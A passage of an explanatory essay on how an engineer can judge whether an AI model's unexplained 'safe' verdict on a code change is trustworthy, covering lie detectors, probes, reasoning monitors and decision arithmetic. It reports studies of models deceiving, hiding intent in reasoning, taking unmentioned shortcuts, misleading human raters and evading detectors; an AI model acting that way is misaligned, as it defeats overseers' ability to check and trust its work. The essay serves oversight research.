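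The simplest detector was a prompt that quoted the exchange back to the same model and had it rate, from 1 to 100, how likely the reply was to contain a false statement. This gave an average AUROC of 0.82. The best detector was the same model after training on examples of honest confession, such as one in which a model admits that it wrongly told a driver that a car with grinding brakes was safe to drive. It reached 0.88.

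Probing did worse than this kind of prompting and fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues repeated Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' set-up on Claude Haiku 3.5 and got an AUROC of 0.696, compared with the 0.964 originally reported for a Llama model. Their best variation on that test reached 0.816. They dropped the method after poor results in two of their settings.

However, Wang and colleagues trained three of their models to lie or to hide an ability, without training them to defend the lies when asked about them in another context. A model that had learned to protect its lies might also rate them as true. The 0.82 may therefore be too high for the deceptive version of the payments model.

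The engineer can try this method because it needs no access to activations. She pastes the exchange into a new conversation as a transcript and asks whether the AI in it lied. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) found that this wording worked better than "did you lie?" for models of every size tested. Model size mattered a lot. With simple prompts, Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98–0.99, while Gemma 3 27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80. Training Gemma models as detectors raised their AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lies in the training data, but only to 0.70–0.75 on other types.

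A confession isn't proof either. When Cooney and colleagues asked an ordinary copy of Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden behaviours it had never learned, it confessed to them in 17.5–20% of its answers. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%.

### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

A model can believe its answer and still give reasons that played no part in producing it. Hopkins and colleagues taught models through examples that a star marked the correct choice in a quiz, then put the star on a wrong choice. When asked how best to record the size, number and weight of fish in several lakes, the model picked the starred answer, "a graph". It explained that graphs suit quantitative measurements and did not mention the star. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the part of the model that writes explanations may have no access to what decided the answer, in which case the model isn't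 concealing anything.

Anthropic's 2025 work on attribution graphs, summarised in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, can sometimes expose such a gap. The method approximates the network with more readable components called features, each of which responds to something like "a number near 0.8" or "a French word". It then maps which features influenced which others as the model produced a particular word. Researchers can test a link by suppressing a feature and checking whether the output changes.

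In the arithmetic case, the problem was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down. Claude can't work out that cosine in its head. The user added that they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 times 0.8 was 4, so the answer was 4. The graph showed that Claude had got the 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5, although its written steps ran from the cosine to the answer. The real cosine is about 0.755, so the right answer is 3.

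On an easier problem involving the square root of 0.64, the graph showed Claude computing the root, as its written solution said. That solution looks like the one for the harder problem, and a reader would need the graph to tell which one matched Claude's computation.

A derivation built backwards from its answer can still be valid, as Barnes and Christiano's point about honest debaters implies. But its existence doesn't support the answer, because the model might have produced an equally neat derivation for a different answer. If a trace showed that the payments model had settled on "safe" first and written the 10,000 steps to fit, the engineer could still check the steps, but the number of steps would give her no reason to trust the answer.

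Tracing is far too slow to use on the whole argument. According to Anthropic, the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts, and people needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. At two hours a step, one person would need about ten working years to get through 10,000 steps.

Work from late 2026 on individual neurons may make tracing more accurate. Researchers had turned to features because they thought single neurons mixed unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job. Anthropic researchers separately found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* (2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. If these findings hold,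 researchers could trace the network itself instead of an approximation. That would remove one source of error, but it would not shorten a long argument.

The engineer can run a cruder test without looking inside the model. Suppose the model's stated reason for calling the change safe is that the database rejects duplicate keys. She can delete that rule from a copy of the code and have a fresh copy of the model review it. If the verdict is still "safe" with the same confidence, the rule probably didn't produce the original verdict, unless the model has a second reason that is sufficient by itself.

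### A simpler reason that the model isn't giving

The payments model claims that it can't give a shorter argument without leaving out something that matters. To prove that this is a lie, a detector would have to show that the model has such an argument. The closest experiments are on models that falsely deny having some knowledge or ability.

Moustafa and colleagues included one such test, in which a model denied having information about a hazardous task, though it had shown elsewhere that it did. Their simplest probe, trained on other lies, had an AUROC of 0.13 or 0.14, depending on the layer. Reversing its scores would raise this to about 0.87 but would make the probe fail on lies it had detected correctly, and nobody could tell in advance when to reverse them. Probes trained on part of the same dataset reached 0.94 to 0.95.

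Hopkins and colleagues found it nearly impossible to detect deliberate underperformance with detectors trained on other types of lies. In one exception, a detector trained on models that falsely denied an ability involving ASCII text also worked well on models that deliberately played bad chess moves. False claims of inability may therefore have something in common, so it would be worth training a detector on several of them and testing it on complexity excuses.

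*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a method for reading knowledge that a model won't reveal. The researchers tested it on models built to hide information and on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. They also trained a model to evade the method. Multiple-choice questions come with a list of possible answers, but nobody can write a similar list of the simpler arguments that the payments model might be withholding.

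Even a detector that read the model's current knowledge perfectly could miss a simpler argument that the model would find if it tried, as happened with the Riemann proof. Asking the model to try again is therefore a better test of the excuse than any of these detectors.

### Why detectors are hard to validate

To measure how well a deception detector works, researchers need answers they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that they lack such answers for strategic deception, the kind that matters most. Deception is strategic when a system tries to create a false belief to bring about some outcome.

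Much deceptive behaviour is a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without planning to. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then play in the garden, either because it expects to fool its owner or because whining has opened the door before. One way to tell which is to watch what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned only a response to the name, with no aim of making Alice believe anything. A detector that works on reflexive deception may miss strategic deception, and vice versa.

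The engineer can use the same test as for the dog. She could tell one copy of the model that the company will deploy the change if she accepts the explanation, and tell another that the company has cancelled the change and wants the explanation only for its records. The explanation should be the same in both cases if the model is honestly reporting complexity or giving a complicated answer by reflex. If the model gives the short argument only when told the change is cancelled, she has some evidence of strategy, though a capable model might recognise the test.

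Role-play makes labelling harder still. In one widely used test, the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the president whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the president a false assurance, which the test counts as a lie, but it also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When researchers asked it who would write prompts like those in the test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. A model that treats the scene as fiction may not be deceiving anyone, just as an actor who speaks false lines isn't deceiving the audience.

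A prompt can also change what a model believes. When researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. But Gemini dropped most of its roles in the secret service test and similar scenes as soon as someone told it to stop. So it may have sincerely accepted that it was Qwen. If so, a detector would be right not to flag the claim.

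Researchers can label an answer deceptive when the model's written reasoning states a plan to deceive, but this method labels the answer honest whenever the plan is unstated. They can also train a secret into a model, as Cooney and colleagues did, but then they have to show that the model believes the secret. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. The tests can then include only lies that some method can detect. The same researchers surveyed seven existing families of such models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

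Ordinary labelling errors add to the uncertainty. About a quarter of Hopkins and colleagues' labels changed when a second model reviewed them with full information. In one part of a popular benchmark, an automated check by Cooney and colleagues did not support 34% of the labels that marked answers as lies. With error rates like these, a small difference between two detectors is weak evidence that one is better.

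*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* leaves open the possibility that detectors trained on simple cases will work on strategic deception, but nobody can currently test this. Developers may also have trained the model against a detector. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) reports that such training can make a model either more honest or better at evasion.

### How much an alarm or a silence is worth

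Suppose 3% of a model's answers are deceptive, and a detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The 5% is realistic, since most of Wang and colleagues' detectors flagged about that share of replies to ordinary requests, some of them because the replies were inaccurate. Among 10,000 answers, the detector flags 240 of the 300 deceptive ones and 485 of the other 9,700. Only about a third of its 725 flags are correct.

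An alarm is still a good reason to look harder, because it raises the chance that an answer is deceptive from 3% to 33%. But if the engineer treated every alarm as proof, she would wrongly accuse the model two times out of three. When there is no alarm, the chance falls to about 0.6%, since 60 of those 9,275 answers are deceptive.

Those figures assume a better detector than the ones Cooney and colleagues tested on learned lies. A detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.65 might, for example, catch 35% of lies and wrongly flag 5% of honest answers. Then about 18% of the answers it flagged would be deceptive, and the chance of deception in an answer it didn't flag would fall only from 3% to 2.1%.

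A lie detector isn't designed to catch false answers that the model believes. If the payments model relied on wrong documentation, it would represent "the change is safe" as true. Suppose that 700 of the 10,000 answers are honest mistakes, in addition to the 300 deceptive ones, so that 10% are false. The better detector would flag 35 of the mistakes by accident and miss the other 665. With the 60 deceptive answers it missed, that leaves 725 false answers among the 9,275 that raised no alarm. Even with the better detector, the absence of an alarm would lower the chance that the code is unsafe only from 10% to 7.8%.

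## Deciding whether to accept the answer

Suppose the engineer has no proof or decisive test, only three weaker results. The model answered consistently when she reworded her questions, it held up under cross-examination, and a probe on its activations flagged nothing. To combine these results, she needs to estimate how often right answers pass each test and how often wrong answers do.

### Combining three tests

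The numbers in this example are invented. Of 1,000 answers like this one, 900 are honest and right, 70 are honest and mistaken, and 30 are deceptive and false.

| | Honest and right | Honest and mistaken | Deceptive and false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share before testing | 90% | 7% | 3% |
| Chance of passing the consistency check | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Chance of passing cross-examination | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
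| Chance that the probe stays silent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Chance of passing all three | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Answers left out of 1,000 | 693 | 19 | 10 |
| Share after testing | 96.0% | 2.6% | 1.4% |

The last three rows assume that the tests are independent within each group, meaning that passing one doesn't change the chance of passing another.

The tests eliminate 73% of the mistaken answers and 66% of the deceptive ones, so deception makes up a larger share of the false answers that remain. Most of the protection against deception comes from the probe. With only the two text-based tests, the mistaken share would fall from 7% to 2.7%, but the deceptive share would fall only from 3% to 2.6%, because a deceptive model can keep its false answers consistent. If the probe did little better than guessing, as the standard one did on lies learned in training, it would add almost nothing to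 those two tests.

The tests may also overlap. Consistency checks and cross-examination both test for contradictions, so an answer that passes cross-examination, the harder test, may be almost certain to pass the consistency check. If every such answer passes, the consistency check adds no information, and the shares after all three tests are 94.6% right, 3.9% mistaken and 1.5% deceptive. The chance that an accepted answer is false is then 5.4% instead of 4.0%.

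The engineer can avoid assuming that the tests are independent by running all three on old changes with known outcomes and counting how many pass every test. This works for right answers and honest mistakes, but she will have few confirmed deceptions to count, so her estimate for the deception column will be poor.

The starting shares are also hard to estimate. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) reports how often AI agents cheated in 25 scenarios designed by the security company Gray Swan. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time, and several other developers' models had rates above 10%. Cheating on a task differs from using complexity as a false excuse, so these figures suggest only that 3% is a plausible starting point and that the right number depends on the model.

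### How costly a mistake she can risk

Let p be the chance that the answer is right, V the gain from accepting a right answer compared with keeping the old code, and L the loss from accepting a false one. Accepting beats rejecting on average if

pV > (1 − p)L, or L/V < p/(1 − p)

With independent tests, p/(1 − p) is about 24. If a safe change is worth $100,000 to the company, the engineer should accept it only if a false acceptance would cost less than about $2.4 million. The limit was 9 times the value of a right answer before any testing, and it is about 18 times with the overlapping tests. The limit also depends heavily on the starting shares. With independent tests and mistakes still at 7%, it would be about 33 times if 0.8% of answers were deceptive instead of 3%, and about 12 times if 10% were.

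About 207 of the 278 answers that fail at least one test are right, so failing a test is weaker evidence of a wrong answer than it may seem. Accepting an answer from this group is still worthwhile if the harm from accepting a wrong answer is less than about 2.9 times the benefit of accepting a right one. The tests change her decision only when that ratio is between about 3 and 24. Below that range she should accept the answer whatever the test results, and above it she should reject it.

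### Rejecting every unexplained answer

The simplest rule is to reject any answer that the model can't explain, which requires no estimates of pass rates. This rule makes most sense when accepting a wrong answer would be ruinous and nobody else can check it. In the example, though, it rejects 693 right answers that had passed every test in order to avoid 29 wrong ones.

Economists also argue that suspicion makes honest parties explain themselves. If buyers assume the worst about any product with complicated terms, the seller with the best terms has good reason to state them plainly. The second-best seller must then do the same, or buyers will confuse it with worse sellers. This process, called unravelling, continues until only the worst seller still uses complicated terms.

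*Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) tested this in a laboratory. In each round, a sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 10 and a receiver tried to guess it. The sender wanted a high guess and the receiver wanted an accurate one. The sender could not lie, but could report the number plainly or as a string of up to 20 numbers that added up to it.

Senders used five or fewer numbers in less than half of their reports, and 15 or more in most of the others. If receivers had been suspicious enough, senders would have reported every number above 1 plainly. Senders tended to write short reports when the secret number was 8 or above and long ones when it was 3 or below. For the numbers in between, they wrote long reports about a third of the time. This benefited senders because receivers guessed too high when the secret number was low or in the middle. Receivers still did this in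 the second half of the session, even though they learned the true number after every round.

Jin and colleagues suggest two reasons for receivers' errors. About 13% of participants were naive about the senders' strategy and overestimated the average number behind a complex report. About 34% were overconfident, thinking they had done better on a mathematics test than they had. A receiver who quickly adds up a long report and gets 7 should suspect an arithmetic slip, because complex reports rarely concealed numbers that high, but an overconfident receiver just guesses 7. When the researchers modelled the guesses, naivety alone could not reproduce the errors on middle numbers, but adding overconfidence could.

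The engineer could make the same mistake with a long argument that she thinks she has followed.

However, every sender in this experiment could have given a simple report, so assuming the worst was never unfair to a sender who couldn't simplify. The payments model may be unable to give a simple report. Unravelling then breaks down, because clarity no longer distinguishes an honest model from a deceptive one. If many users adopted the rule, developers would also have a strong incentive to build models that always offer an explanation, either by accepting the legibility tax or by producing explanations that are merely plausible.

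### Separating information from obfuscation

Companies have both honest and strategic reasons to use complex language. Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018), in *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, tried to separate these reasons in quarterly earnings calls, where managers present results and then discuss them with financial analysts. A technical business may need technical language, but earlier researchers had generally treated complicated language as a sign that managers were hiding something.

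Bushee and colleagues used the analysts' language as a benchmark. Analysts want to understand the company and have little reason to obscure it, so if they also use complicated language, the subject is probably complicated. The researchers treated the part of the managers' complexity that the benchmark predicts as information and the rest as obfuscation.

Calls with more of the information component were associated with a smaller gap between what insiders and outside investors knew, while calls with more obfuscation were associated with a larger one. Arnold (2018), in a digest of the article, links the obfuscation component to a decline of as much as 12% in liquidity, the ease of trading a company's shares. Huang and Bushee (2019), in *Do Analysts and Investors Efficiently Respond to Managerial Linguistic Complexity*, found that obfuscation tended to come before poor earnings growth and information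 before good growth. A measure of total complexity would have mixed these effects.

The engineer can get a similar benchmark by asking a colleague with no stake in the change, or a model from another developer, how long an argument for this kind of change ought to be. If the estimate is about 9,000 steps, the payments model's 10,000 is not suspicious. If it is 500, she should ask what the other 9,500 are for. The extra steps would not prove obfuscation, because they could address real difficulties that only the payments model has found. Finding such difficulties may be why she uses a stronger model.

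### Accepting only when little is at stake

Another rule is to accept an unexplained answer only where a mistake would do little damage. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in outlining how a developer might argue that a model trained by debate is safe for research inside an AI company. It uses Christiano's definition of low stakes, under which a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. If R is the most damage any one decision can do, and k is how long it takes before developers can retrain the model, then R × k must be small compared with the total value at stake.

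With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions, compared with a fully aligned system, would grow at most in proportion to Rk√T. Quadrupling the number of decisions would therefore double the limit on total loss and halve the limit on average loss per decision.

In Buhl and colleagues' example, one copy of the model advises developers but can't run code. Another does research for about 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back a report. The developers then reset the datacentre, which limits how many harmful actions the model could coordinate. Even with these precautions, they don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind, partly because it depends on solving open problems in debate training.

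The engineer could limit the possible harm by releasing the change to 1% of transactions for a day. At two million transactions a month, that is about 670 transactions. If the new code charged all of them twice and each cost $50 to fix, the company would lose about $33,500.

Such a trial limits the damage, but it is weak evidence that the code is safe. About half the time, it would miss a flaw that affects one transaction in a thousand. It also delays most of the benefit of a good change. And it doesn't help with irreversible harm, such as a leak of customers' card numbers, which could be serious even on the first day.

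*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) lists staged deployment and avoiding extreme stakes among its main remedies for honest mistakes by AI systems. For a model that knowingly acts against its developer's intentions, it adds the precautions a company would take against an untrusted employee, such as monitoring and limited access. A staged release works less well against such a model, because the model might behave well during the trial. The engineer should therefore also restrict what the new code can reach.

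### Waiting for outside verification

The engineer could also miss the Friday deadline and have someone else check the change. Investors seem to respond to complexity similarly. The American Accounting Association (2017) describes a study by Asay, Elliott and Rennekamp in which investors relied more on outside information when a company's disclosures were hard to read, which partly cancelled any advantage from obfuscation. The receivers in the experiment by Jin and colleagues had no outside source. The accounting study also suggests that readable disclosures can make investors rely too much on the company's own account, so a clear explanation from the payments model is no reason to skip an outside check the engineer would otherwise have made.

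Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on its price. Suppose a safe change is worth $100,000 and has passed the three independent tests. An outside review would cost $20,000, and the delay would reduce the value of a safe change by $10,000. The review always passes safe code and misses one flaw in ten. If L is the cost of a false acceptance, the average results are:

- Accept now: 0.960 × $100,000 − 0.040 × L
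- Review first: 0.960 × $90,000 − $20,000 − 0.004 × L
- Reject: $0

| Cost of a false acceptance | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Less than about $820,000 | Accept now |
| Between about $820,000 and $16.5 million | Review first |
| More than about $16.5 million | Reject |

Without the review, she would have to start rejecting such changes at $2.4 million. But if the review missed half of the flaws, it would be the best choice only between about $1.5 million and $3.3 million. The relevant measure is how well the reviewer finds flaws that three tests have already missed, and these flaws are probably harder to find than ordinary ones.

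The reviewer should examine the code before reading the model's reasoning. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's actions. It missed 19% of the records with violations, and 51% when it also received GPT-6 Astra's full written reasoning. OpenAI's account of the test doesn't explain the difference or give the number of records, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The institute warns that models from the same family may miss similar problems.

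### When developers train on a signal

All these calculations assume that the pass rates stay the same, but training can change them. Suppose developers reward a model whenever a probe doesn't flag its answer. The model can earn the same reward by deceiving less often or by deceiving in ways the probe doesn't detect. If the second happens, a larger share of deceptive answers will go unflagged, and the absence of a flag will be weaker evidence of honesty.

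In the worked example, suppose training raised the probability that the probe does not flag a deceptive answer from 0.50 to 0.95, the same as for a right answer. Then 2.7% of the answers that passed all three tests would be deceptive, instead of 1.4%. Accepting an answer that passed would be worthwhile only if a false acceptance did at most 18 times as much harm as a right answer did good. If the engineer still used the old figures, she would think the limit was 24 times.

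Researchers saw this effect early on in models trained for human approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models on questions about long passages and on programming problems, using the kind of imperfect reward developers use to approximate human judgment. The models became better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the questions and 18.3 on the programs.

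Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding only correct answers and programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the training did not improve the explanations, so people found them unconvincing and often said they were unsure whether the answers were right.

As a signal, written reasoning has the same weakness. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalising a model for "bad thoughts" did not stop most of its misbehaviour and led it to hide its intent.

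Google published a more detailed case in October 2026. In one small training run, not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. During training, the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

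A developer who watched only the wording would have concluded that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change.

The change makes reading the model's reasoning much less useful. Suppose one solution in ten takes a shortcut, and a monitor catches exactly the shortcuts that the reasoning mentions. If the monitor finds nothing, the chance that a solution still took a shortcut is 1.2% at the start of such a run and 3.9% at the end.

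Training with a lie detector can sometimes make models honest. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a detector to help label training examples. When models trained on their own answers, some learned to evade the detector and were deceptive more than 85% of the time. The same method produced honest models if the detector caught enough lies, or if training kept the model close enough to its starting point. Training on a fixed set of answers kept deception below 25% at realistic detector accuracies.

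In an example that Cundy and Gleave examined by hand, the detector's score depended strongly on whether the answer was true, but also somewhat on features unrelated to truth. A model can therefore improve its score by becoming more honest or by changing those other features, which may explain why either result is possible.

A signal can also weaken even when nobody trains on it directly. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, OpenAI researchers compared models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found that newer ones more often solve hard problems without writing out intermediate steps. The causes include greater ability, changes in design and training, and the cost of long reasoning. The researchers caution that a model's ability to control its written reasoning doesn't prove an intent to deceive. In some of their tests, models with more control were no better at evading monitoring.

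### Which signals to keep out of training

Developers can train a model on a signal fairly safely if it is hard for the model to satisfy that signal without doing what they want. A machine-checked proof of a statement that the developers wrote themselves is close to such a signal. Software tests are less safe, and human approval is less safe still.

Developers should keep signals that merely correlate with honesty out of training if anyone plans to use them as evidence later. These include probes, monitors that read written reasoning, the model's answers when asked whether it lied, and the particular questions used in consistency checks and cross-examination. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accidental penalty as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI also advises against strong training pressure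 on written reasoning, and suggests that a separate model could clean it up or summarise it for users.

Developers can act on what a monitor finds without using it in training. According to Google's safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company avoids training against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, but does use their findings to harden its systems. For example, if a monitor reveals that a coding task rewards shortcuts, developers can fix the task, which reduces the incentive for shortcuts and keeps the monitor useful. Mowshowitz thinks that pressure on written reasoning has so far been too weak to do serious damage in practice, although indirect pressure may be making the reasoning harder to monitor.

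Cundy and Gleave's results suggest that a very accurate detector might be worth training on. A developer who tried this would need a second, quite different detector not used in training. If the first detector stopped flagging answers while the second continued to, the model would probably have learned to evade the first detector rather than to be honest.

Developers can also make a signal less reliable by using it to choose between models. Suppose a developer builds ten versions of a model, all deceptive, and releases the first one that passes a final honesty test. If each version has an independent 50% chance of passing, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one will pass, even though none was trained on the test.

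The engineer can make the same mistake on a small scale by sending the code change back whenever it fails a test and accepting the first version that passes all three. Suppose she allows up to three attempts, the test results are independent each time, and the new versions are no more likely to be right than the first. Nearly all the right answers then pass, but so do 61% of the mistaken ones and 71% of the deceptive ones. Accepting a change that passes is now worthwhile only if the loss from a false acceptance is less than about 14 times the value of a right answer, down from 24 times. To avoid this, she can keep one test in reserve, run it only on the final version, and reject the change if it fails that test.
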